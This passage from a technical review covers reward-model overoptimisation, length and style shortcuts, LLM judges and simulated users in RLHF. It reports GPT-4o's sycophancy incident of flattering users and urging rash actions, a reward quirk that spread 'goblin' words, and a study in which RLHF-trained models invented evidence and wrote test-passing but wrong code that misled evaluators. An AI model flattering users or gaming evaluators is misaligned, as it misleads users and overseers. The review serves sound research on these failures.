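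The experiments tested how this limit depends on the labels. The researchers used reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the peak gold score. Log M fitted the peaks nearly as well as the predicted square root of log M, and sometimes slightly better when the labels were noisy. The results are therefore strong evidence that the peak grows slowly with M, but much weaker evidence for the exact formula. The researchers also didn't train any policy by reinforcement learning.

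DPO and similar methods, which skip the reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that their win rate rose and then fell, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted this pattern with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

### Length, formatting and other shortcuts

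A shortcut is a surface feature that usually goes with a preferred answer and is easier to learn than quality. Length is the best-known example. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, along with a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel that, as its name implies, goes by length alone. On hard prompts, the baseline agreed with the human choice 59.8% of the time, slightly more often than a 340-billion-parameter reward model (59.3%). On questions with checkable answers, it was right only 46% of the time. A reward model can therefore improve its score on human votes by favouring length without getting better at identifying correct answers.

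Formatting and tone can have the same effect. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with 4 billion parameters on the human-labelled HelpSteer3 dataset. On RM-Bench, it was right on 91.3% of easy pairs but only 41.3% of hard ones, where surface cues are a poor guide to quality. Random guessing would score 50%. On the hard pairs, a version with 8 billion parameters scored 49.8%, and three well-known public reward models scored between 46.6% and 54.9%.

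Removing one shortcut from the objective doesn't necessarily stop overoptimisation. In the 2024 study of direct alignment, correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the win rate still fell with further training, and the correction may have made the decline worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on length.

Agreement with the user is harder to isolate than length because agreeing is often right. If a user states a correct fact, a good answer confirms it, and raters will prefer that answer. A reward model can learn to separate accuracy from agreement only if the labels include enough cases where the user is wrong and the rater notices. Otherwise, the policy can become sycophantic, meaning it flatters users or endorses what they already think.

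### Two faults that reached ChatGPT users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of ChatGPT users at 500 million a week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

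OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early explanation. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

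A small change in weights can reverse an incentive. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score on the main signal by 0.3 points and raises its score from users' ratings by 1 point. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and users' ratings have 10%, flattery changes the total by −0.17, so training discourages it. If the weights are 70% and 30%, flattery changes the total by +0.09, so training encourages it. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights or measured how much each change contributed, and it lists memory and fresher data among the other possible causes.

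OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users was also positive, but it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. It therefore mostly measured whether people liked the model, which was close to what the new reward had trained the model to achieve. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

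*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks and found that the reward meant to encourage this personality gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

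The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI says this happened because model-written answers containing the words had entered the data for later training. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

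OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the Nerdy reward, so this may not have been an error learned from human preferences. It still shows that a small scoring error can have wide effects. Mentions of goblins are also easy to count, whereas a slight increase in agreement or false confidence would have had no such distinctive word to search for.

### When people approve wrong answers

Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out rater error, because their gold judge is right by definition. Real raters can prefer an answer that only looks good. Gao and colleagues cite a case in which human feedback trained a robotic hand to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A reward model that predicted those raters perfectly would have rewarded that behavior too.

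Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes language models better at misleading people. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code. The researchers asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computing or electronics to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task. The evaluators didn't know which version wrote each output, and they earned more for correct judgments.

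For reading, one reward model learned from earlier judgments of similar arguments, and another from Chatbot Arena votes. Programming had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the policy was rewarded when its programs passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had found that people check code in much the same way.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
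|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong. Accuracy hardly improved on any task, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than guessing. Approval rose much less than their error rate, which suggests they also rejected more correct answers.

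Wen and colleagues found that the trained models selected or invented evidence, and wrote less readable programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were still wrong. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting flaws that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but did no better than chance on these models.

The evaluators had ten minutes per program and three minutes per reading question, which was too little time to read the whole passage. They had to rely heavily on the argument itself, so the error rates are for people working in a hurry, as paid labellers often do.

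A more serious doubt is whether the training was sound. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute the general idea that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But the percentages in the table may largely reflect a faulty training run, so they are weak evidence of how often sound training would produce the same result.

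### Remedies and their limits

A KL penalty, the most common safeguard, limits how much the policy changes, whether the changes are good or bad. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty only made the gold score settle earlier. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so its effect was like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

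The penalty can also be too weak to stop the policy from overusing a trick that the starting model already uses occasionally. The policy that best balances the score against the penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), apart from a common factor, where β is now the strength of the penalty. Suppose 5% of the starting model's answers open with praise for the user, and the reward model overrates these by 0.15 but otherwise scores all answers equally. With β at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, the odds of praise rise twentyfold, and 51% of answers open with it. If the reward model overrates praise by 0.3, the share rises to 96%.

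Ensembles of reward models can catch errors that the penalty misses. If three models score an answer 6, 2 and 1, the average is still a decent 3, but the disagreement suggests that this score may be unreliable. Training on the lowest score, or on the average minus an amount that grows with disagreement, removes much of the incentive to write that answer. This fails when all the models make the same mistake. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites several studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, including one whose title ends with "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

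Fresh labels deal with the cause that Gao and colleagues consider most important, because raters judge the policy's current answers instead of the starting model's. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula predicts

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

Using the earlier values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 2.7 from 1.36 to 3.24. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model has to be as good as the last, which could require a full new set of labels each time. Fresh labels also don't reduce the random error that α reflects or correct mistakes that raters keep making, such as rewarding flattery.

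DynaCF, the method of Liu, Miao and colleagues, tries to weaken shortcuts while the reward model is learning. Simple rules rewrite each preferred answer so that its content stays the same but its formatting, wordiness or tone becomes more neutral. During training, the method compares the reward model's preference for the original answer with its preference for the rewritten one. Ignoring an extra charge for reversed preferences, the weight of each label is

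w = max(0.1, 1 − change in the score gap)

If the preferred answer leads by 1.2 before the rewrite and 0.8 after it, the change is 0.4 and the label has a weight of 0.6. If it instead trails by 0.2 after the rewrite, the weight falls to the minimum. The reward model therefore learns least from the pairs in which its preference depends on presentation.

On the hard RM-Bench pairs, the method raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion one. Style had pulled the smaller model's accuracy below chance, and the method brought it up to chance. Measuring the sensitivity only once, before training, lowered accuracy to 38.5%, worse than with no correction, because the reward model hasn't yet learned any shortcuts to detect. The rules remove only the surface features that someone listed, and they can't turn a flattering answer into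 an equally good candid one. Liu, Miao and colleagues report only benchmark scores, so it is unclear whether a policy trained against the improved reward model would write better answers.

### Accurate reward models and disappointing policies

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on pairs held out from training. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss are about equally robust to optimisation. But the reward models in their experiment had the same design and learned from the same gold judge. In practice, developers choose between models with different labels, training methods and blind spots.

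Frick and colleagues tested nine public reward models more realistically. They had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, used each reward model to select the preferred answers, and trained a separate copy of Llama on each set of choices with DPO. People then cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models on Chatbot Arena. A lead of 38 points on the Arena's scale, which works like a chess rating, corresponds to winning about 55% of the time.

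| Reward model | Agreement with human votes, hard prompts | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| No further training | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
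| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

Accuracy on human votes was the best single predictor of policy quality that Frick and colleagues found, and the most accurate reward models produced the best policies. But the correlation in this table is about 0.7, so accuracy accounts for only about half of the variation, and with nine reward models the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. InternLM2-7B and the smaller Skywork had almost the same accuracy, but they led to policies 28 points apart. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement over the untrained Llama.

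Scores on standard benchmarks could be even more misleading. The two Skywork models were among the four that failed to improve Llama, yet they scored 93.8% and 92.5% on RewardBench, for years a common way to rank reward models, in results that Liu, Miao and colleagues collected. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor, they scored 75.8% and 73.1%.

A change in how a reward model evaluates responses can also leave its RewardBench 2 score almost the same. DynaCF changed the 8-billion-parameter model's overall score on that benchmark by only 0.1 points, but raised its accuracy on the hard RM-Bench pairs by 4.6 points.

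A reward model's average score over many kinds of pairs can hide the one weakness that a policy will exploit. Frick and colleagues found that scores in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the later human votes better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Their experiment probably understates the problem, because DPO used answers written before training and so gave the policy less chance than PPO would have to find the reward model's errors. A closer test would evaluate a reward model on answers from a policy already trained against it, with people comparing the answers it scores highest with ordinary ones. A few hundred comparisons would show whether people still prefer the highest-scoring answers.

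## Machine raters in place of human labels

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the machine rater's choices were correct by definition. Developers also use machine raters to label training data for real systems. There the aim is to match people, so it matters how often, and on which answers, the raters' choices differ from people's.

### Building a simulated rater

The simplest design starts from a known score and adds human failings. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built raters of this kind for four tasks with simulated robots. Their perfect teacher always picks the clip with the higher true score. Each of the others changes one thing:

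- The stochastic teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it makes more errors on close pairs.
- The mistaken teacher reverses 10% of its choices, however large the gap.
- The short-sighted teacher gives each moment 0.9 times the weight of the next. An event 20 steps before the end of a clip has about 12% of the weight of the last step.
- The skipping teacher gives no label when neither clip earns enough.
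- The tie-giving teacher marks clips with similar scores as equal.

The type of error matters as much as the number of errors. If one clip scores 0.2 higher than the other, the stochastic teacher picks it 55% of the time and the mistaken teacher 90%. If it scores 5 higher, the stochastic teacher picks it 99% of the time and the mistaken teacher still 90%. The two learning algorithms in the study did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tie-giving teachers, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken ones. For a hard-to-train four-legged robot, the skipping and tie-giving teachers helped more than the perfect one.

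This design needs a true score, which written answers don't have. A second design fits a reward model to human choices, then draws each label at random from the model's predicted probabilities, as Google DeepMind's simulator did. The random draws imitate disagreement between raters, but they all come from one fitted set of scores, so the labels reflect its mistakes.

The third and most common design is a prompted LLM judge, which can choose between two answers or rate each one. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each, produces a finer score than a single whole number. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) asked GPT models to rate metaphors on qualities such as familiarity. For "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 0.037 to a rating of 1, 0.768 to 2 and 0.195 to 3. The weighted average is 2.158,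 which resembles an average of several people's ratings more than a single 2 does.

Some developers add written principles to the judge's instructions. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), the model writes two answers to a prompt, and an AI judge picks one using a short list of principles called the constitution. Other developers add a persona, a description of the person whose choice the judge should predict, such as a retired nurse who likes short answers. The persona gives the judge instructions but no new data about nurses.

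### Why AlpacaFarm reversed a quarter of its labels

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator that lets researchers compare training methods without buying human labels each time. They began with a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (66%). But GPT-4's labels did not reproduce people's inconsistency, and experiments that used them could give qualitatively different results from experiments with human labels, especially on overoptimisation.

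The researchers therefore made the simulator worse on purpose by creating 13 simulated annotators from different language models, prompt formats and examples, and then reversing 25% of the labels at random. Two copies of the same annotator, each with a quarter of its labels reversed, would agree 62.5% of the time, which is close to the human agreement rate.

Reversing labels at a uniform rate is a crude model of human error. People rarely prefer a useless answer to an excellent one, but the simulator picks the useless one a quarter of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to many such labels would never put two answers more than about 1.1 points apart, because that gap corresponds to a 75/25 split.

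Even so, the simulator was good enough for its purpose, which was to find good training methods that developers would then use with human labels. Dubois and colleagues ranked methods trained and judged in simulation and compared the ranking with one based on human labels and human judges. The rank correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 when they counted only the models they had trained themselves. They left out the reversals when judging finished systems, because uniform noise doesn't change which system ranks first. With 25% reversals, a 60% win rate falls to 55% but is still a win. A rater that ranks methods correctly could still be a poor source of labels for a product.

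### The case for machine labels

Machine labels cost far less than human ones. AlpacaFarm's cost $6 per 1,000, about a fiftieth of the human price. In 2026, labeling 1,000 comparisons with one GPT-5.5 call each costs about $3.50, judging by figures in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026). Paying people the US minimum wage to make 1,000 comparisons, at seven minutes each, would cost about $840. If a judge matches people 80% of the time and its errors are random, a developer needs about three of its labels, costing about a cent in total, for each label without such errors.

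A machine rater also lets developers change the training objective without collecting new human labels, which was one motive for *Constitutional AI*. A company that decides its chatbot refuses too often can edit a principle and relabel the data the same day. People can also inspect the principles, unlike the private standards of thousands of crowd workers. The paper's method trained a relatively harmless and non-evasive assistant without any human labels about harm.

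*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared training on human labels with training on labels from a language model, which is known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The two gave comparable results on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. AI labels improved on a model trained only by imitation even when the judge was the same model as the starting policy. Because the judge was not a stronger model, this gain suggests that a model can sometimes recognise a better answer than it usually writes. Using the judge's scores directly during reinforcement learning, with no reward model in between, did better than the standard version of RLAIF. The judge then rates the policy's current answers, so its labels don't go out of date, but the developer has to run it for every answer.

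Later studies also compared machine ratings with behavioral and brain measurements. Mangiaterra and colleagues had GPT models rate 687 English and Italian metaphors that people had already rated, and found that the models' ratings were highly stable between sessions. The GPT ratings also predicted response times and brain activity about as well as human ratings did, for the metaphors on which earlier experiments had measured them. This is strong evidence of validity because a response time isn't an opinion that the model could have learned to imitate. However, the models may have seen some of the human ratings, which were online before their training data ended, and rating a metaphor's familiarity is a different task from choosing between two pieces of advice.

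Expert work is a harder test for machine raters. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business specialists wrote 413 questions based on real cases and evaluated answers from six leading language models. Judging the six answers to one question took about five hours. Two specialists independently ranked each set of answers, and then DeepSeek v4-Pro ranked them too. The study measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.34 between two specialists and 0.47 between DeepSeek and an individual specialist. Ignoring ties, two specialists put about 67% of pairs of answers in the same order, and DeepSeek and a specialist about 74%.

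### How people guided the labelling of 40 million pairs

The builders of Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu, Zeng and colleagues, used people to direct the machines. The first of their two stages ran for eight rounds of four steps:

1. People check a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. These labels are the gold set.
2. A reward model trains on machine-labelled pairs, the silver set, and the gold set shows where it goes wrong.
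3. The program searches a pool of public pairs, whose existing labels the developers haven't yet checked, for ones similar to those the reward model found difficult.
4. For each new pair, the program finds similar gold pairs and puts them in the prompt as examples. Several language models then vote on the label.

The third step retrieves more similar pairs when the reward model gives the human choice a lower probability. If that probability, p, is 50% or less, the program retrieves eight pairs. Otherwise it retrieves 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs when p is 60% and one when p is 90%.

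In the second, fully automatic stage, the developers kept each remaining public pair whose existing label matched the best reward model's prediction. They had language models recheck the others, again with gold pairs as examples. They also filtered pairs with a second reward model trained only on human-checked labels. Of the 40 million pairs, they kept 26 million.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the pairs that survived filtering averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison averaged 73.8%, though it was nearly nine times as large. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model.

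In experiments on the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with people raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar gold pairs as examples raised the score by 0.9 points over machine labelling without them.

A further experiment shows where the human advantage came from:

| What the annotators had | Gain over the starting reward model |
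|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | +0.4 |
| Also machine-written notes on what a good answer needs | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and other tools | +3.2 |

Unaided people were hardly better than unaided language models. The 0.4-point difference may be noise, because the three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points before the experiment began. Much of the benefit attributed to human labels came from checking facts and running code. A fairer comparison would give the language models the same tools, which current systems can use.

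The second stage can also miss wrong labels. The developers put all pairs with original human labels into the first stage, so most labels in the second probably came from machines. If a machine label and the reward model both rank a confident wrong answer higher, they will agree, and no one will recheck the pair.

### Sending each pair to a person or a machine

Some designs divide labeling between people and machines by subject. *Constitutional AI* used machine labels for harmlessness, where written rules can cover much of what matters. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review, reports that basic RLAIF made models more harmless but sometimes less correct, which is a reason to keep human raters for other subjects. A 2024 study by Li and colleagues suggested mixing human and AI feedback to keep the models helpful.

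Others divide the work by difficulty. The obvious rule is to have people label the pairs on which the judge is least certain, but that isn't always the best use of their time. Take 10,000 pairs and a budget of 2,000 human labels:

| Pairs | Number | Judge correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 86% | 90% |
| Hard | 2,000 | 56% | 60% |

The final labels are 80.8% correct whether people label all the hard pairs or 2,000 pairs chosen at random, because people are four points more accurate than the judge on both hard and easy pairs. Routing helps only when it sends people the pairs on which they do much better than the judge. If people were right on 90% of the hard pairs, as they are on the easy ones, having them label the hard pairs would raise the total to 86.8%, compared with 82% for random choice.

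In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, when AI ratings nearly tied, one person's rating matched the full panel's winner only about half the time. Many pairs that are hard for machines are therefore hard for people too. Machines also make confident errors, which are missed by a rule that sends only uncertain cases to people. A developer can find these errors by having people label a random sample of the machine's confident cases, and can also use that sample to correct the machine's overall results.

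### Where machine labels fell short

In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger number of machine labels could replace human labels in Chinese. They trained 72-billion-parameter reward models on 37,618 human comparisons, on 332,370 comparisons from GPT-4o, and on combinations of the two. Their test, CheemsBench, uses only human labels, and its score is the average of the share of pairs ordered correctly and the share of prompts with every pair ordered correctly.

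| Training labels | CheemsBench | RewardBench (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.647 | 0.897 |
| GPT-4o | 0.549 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4o, balanced for length | 0.571 | 0.865 |
| GPT-4o, filtered by a model trained on the human labels | 0.632 | 0.909 |
| Human, plus GPT-4o with both corrections | 0.657 | 0.919 |

The reward model trained on machine labels was much worse than the one trained on human labels, despite having nearly nine times as many. The human training labels had an advantage on the test because the researchers collected both with the same protocol. But the human labels also did better on RewardBench, which this advantage can't explain. The filtered machine labels did nearly as well as the human ones, so the human labels were useful both for training and for removing bad machine labels. The judge, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better.

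Wen, Lou and colleagues also relabelled their benchmark with GPT-4o to see whether machine labels could replace human ones. They had each of 26 reward models pick the best of 32 answers to new prompts. Scores on the human-labelled benchmark predicted the quality of the chosen answers better than scores on the machine-labelled version did.

*EuroExec* used a much newer judge, whose scores still differed from the specialists'. The specialists gave the best of the six systems, Claude Fable 5, an average of 4.14 out of 5 and the worst, Mistral Large, 3.04. The judge gave them 4.54 and 2.72, widening the gap from 1.10 to 1.82. It ranked all six systems in the same order as the specialists, which is enough for someone who only wants to know which is best. But a buyer who required answers to meet 55% of the experts' checklist would accept GPT-5.5 on the specialists' figure of 58.4% and reject it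 on the judge's 51.1%.

Arnal and colleagues argue that the stretched scores also explain why the judge correlated so well with people, but stretching alone can't raise Kendall's τ, which depends only on order. A more likely explanation is that the judge is good at telling strong systems from weak ones. A rater that ignored the answers and always ranked the six systems in their usual order might also correlate well with people. Comparing the judge with that rater would show how much the judge's scores depend on the answers themselves. The study tested only one judge, so other models may give different results.

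### Position, length, citations and self-preference

A judge has a position bias if it favours an answer for coming first or second. If coming first adds 0.4 to the log odds, the judge chooses the first of two identical answers 60% of the time. If a developer always lists the old system first, two equally good systems look like a 60/40 win for the old one, and about 150 comparisons would make that look like a real preference. Randomising the order largely fixes this. When one answer is better by 1 in log odds, the judge picks it 80% of the time if it comes first and 65% if it comes second, which averages to 72%, close to the 73% of an unbiased judge. Liu, Zeng and colleagues randomised the order, as did Wen, Lou and colleagues.

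Randomizing the order of the answers doesn't correct a bias toward longer ones, because the longer answer is longer in either position. In the CHEEMS data, the answers GPT-4o preferred were 16% longer on average than those it rejected, compared with 2% for the human labels. Balancing the GPT-4o labels so that the longer answer won as often as the shorter one improved the reward model, but it would have been the wrong correction if people had preferred longer answers.

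Newer judges also respond to signs of authority. Zhao, Wang and Chen added source titles and similar labels to answers to questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from several articles. The additions contained no new content, so a fair judge should call the two versions a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length alone didn't account for the effect.

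The bias was strongest when the answers were nearly equal. When one answer was plainly wrong, the judges picked the correct one at least 93% of the time. In a third set of pairs, both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out a reasoning step. Under the plain instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude always chose the more complete answer.

Telling the judges to ignore citations removed the bias, but strict instructions also made them declare ties when one answer was better. When the prompt told the judge to put correctness first, Claude's rate of choosing the more complete answer fell to 71.5%. Under the strictest prompt, it fell to 11%, and GPT-5.5's fell to 2%. Two people had independently judged the more complete answer better in 91 of these 100 pairs, so most of the ties were wrong.

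Zhao, Wang and Chen avoided this by splitting the judging into two calls. The first removes the citations and summarises each answer's conclusion, reasoning and gaps, and the second compares the summaries. The commercial judges then picked the better answer at least 97% of the time, at five to six times the cost. The first call may have done part of the judging, since it already identifies each answer's gaps.

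Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. *EuroExec* cites a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that found it in language models, and uses a DeepSeek judge because none of the six systems it compares came from DeepSeek. Self-preference matters most when a judge compares different companies' systems. When a judge labels training pairs, both answers often come from the same policy, so neither has the advantage, although the judge might still favour the more typical answer.

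### Two judges with the same accuracy

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, borrow the distinction between reliability and validity from the social sciences. Random errors make a measurement unreliable because it changes when repeated, while systematic errors make it invalid because it keeps giving the same wrong result. The GRAPE review describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. An agreement rate counts both kinds of error in the same way.

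Suppose two judges each agree with people on 80% of pairs, and people prefer the longer answer in half of all pairs. The first judge makes its errors at random, while the second errs only by choosing the longer answer when people prefer the shorter one.

| | Random errors | Errors favour length |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement with people | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement when people prefer the longer answer | 80% | 100% |
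| Agreement when people prefer the shorter answer | 80% | 60% |
| How often the judge picks the longer answer | 50% | 70% |

A reward model trained on the first judge's labels learns that length doesn't matter, which is correct for these people. A model trained on the second judge's labels learns that length raises the odds of winning by a factor of 2.3. More labels make both estimates more precise, but they don't correct the error in the second.

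The difference grows once a policy trains on the labels. Suppose the policy learns to pad its answers, and people prefer the padded version to the original only 20% of the time. The first judge's labels would give the padded answers a win rate of 32%, which is too high but still a clear loss. The second judge's labels would give 52%, so the developer would think the padding had helped. The second judge would agree with people on 68% of these new pairs, but the developer would need new human labels to find that out.

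Taking a majority vote among machine judges doesn't correct a bias they share. Three judges with independent, random errors would be right 90% of the time by majority, but three copies of a judge that favours length would all make the same mistakes. Using judges from different companies helps only if their biases differ.

The human labels in such a comparison can also be a poor standard. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how studies of LLM judges used SummEval, a popular set of human ratings of summaries. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries side by side. One later study had its judge score fluency from 1 to 3 using a definition written for that study, and another gave the judge no definition at all. A high correlation between the human and judge scores is then hard to interpret, because the people and the judge followed different instructions.

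### Whose choices the judge predicts

If 60% of people prefer one answer, a judge that always returns the most likely choice will pick that answer every time. Training on a hundred human labels would put the two answers' scores about 0.4 points apart, but training on a hundred identical machine labels would push the scores further apart for as long as it continued. The reward model would treat a matter of taste as if one answer were plainly wrong. Sampling from the judge's probabilities would help if they matched how people are split. AlpacaFarm's 13 simulated annotators do disagree, but their disagreements come from different prompts and models, so they may not disagree on the same pairs as people do.

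A judge can also predict some groups' preferences better than others'. An overall accuracy of 80% could mean 85% for four-fifths of the population and 60% for the rest. A test with a representative sample of 200 people, each labeling one pair, would estimate the overall accuracy to within about 6 points. Only 40 would belong to the smaller group, so the margin of error for that group would be about 15 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 400 people from that group.

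Evidence is mixed on whether machine raters match people less well in languages other than English. GPT-4o was right on 84.6% of pairs in RewardBench, which is in English. On CheemsBench, which is in Chinese, it was right on only 64.0% of pairs from public datasets and 72.7% of those from real users' requests. The two tests also differ in difficulty, so the drop may not be due to language alone. Mangiaterra and colleagues found no such drop in Italian, where GPT's ratings of how easily a metaphor calls up an image matched human ratings at least as well as in English. All the human ratings came from university students, so the study can't show how well GPT would predict the ratings of older people or people with less schooling.

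Zhang and colleagues found that language models' answers reflect only a small part of the range of values people prefer. Judges built from similar models may therefore predict preferences less accurately for social groups whose values fall outside that part, though the study measured what models write, not how they rate. Giving a judge a persona might improve its predictions, or it might only add a stereotype. Researchers could test this by asking a judge to answer as a devout reader and comparing its choices with those of several hundred devout readers. The comparison would also show whether the judge exaggerates how much those readers agree with each other.

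## Simulated users as stand-ins when conversational systems are tested

The machine raters described so far score text that already exists. A system that handles refunds or books flights has to be tested in conversation, where each customer message changes what the system does next. Developers often use a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer. The simulated user's behaviour affects the result before any judge scores the conversation.

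### How a simulated conversation works

τ-Bench is a widely used set of customer-service tasks. In one of them, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the right keyboard isn't available, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent (a system that can take actions as well as write) doesn't see these instructions. It can look up and change orders in a practice database, and it has to follow the shop's policies. The test has five steps:

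1. The developer gives a language model the customer's goal, the facts the customer knows and sometimes a persona.
2. The model writes the customer's next message.
3. The agent replies, and may look up or change an order.
4. The second and third steps repeat until the simulated customer ends the conversation.
5. A program checks whether the database ended up in the one correct state and whether the agent gave the required information. Some developers have an LLM judge rate the conversation instead.

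Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, write the customer's side as

yₜ ~ π(· | I, S, Hₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the customer's message at turn t, π is the language model, I is what the customer knows and wants, S is the customer's style, and Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far. The agent has to ask questions to learn I, so a simulated customer who states all of it in the first message makes the agent's job much easier, even if every fact is correct.

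An agent's success rate also depends on the simulated user's persona. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) wrote six customer personas, including cooperative, impatient, distracted and sceptical ones, and kept the facts of each task the same. On retail tasks, the average success rate of 12 versions of an agent fell from 47% with the default customer to 27% with the mixture of six personas.

### Behaviour, level and order

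A developer can ask whether a simulated user behaves like a person, whether the agent succeeds as often with it as with people, and whether it puts agents in the same order as people would. These questions can have different answers. Suppose agent A's success rate in simulation is

simulated(A) = human(A) + error(A)

The level is right only if the error is close to zero. If A is better than B with people, the order is right whenever

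human(A) − human(B) > error(B) − error(A)

If simulated customers add 15 points to every agent's success rate, the test still ranks the agents correctly, even though the measured rates are far too high. If the error differs by 5 points between two agents, the test may rank them in the wrong order when one leads by 3 points, but not when it leads by 20.

The errors are likely to differ between agents that ask different things of the customer. Suppose a new version of an agent asks for five confirmations before it changes an order. A simulated customer answers all five, while some people give up after the third. The simulation would then overrate the new version by more than the old one, and the developer might release the worse agent.

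### Customers who are too easy to serve

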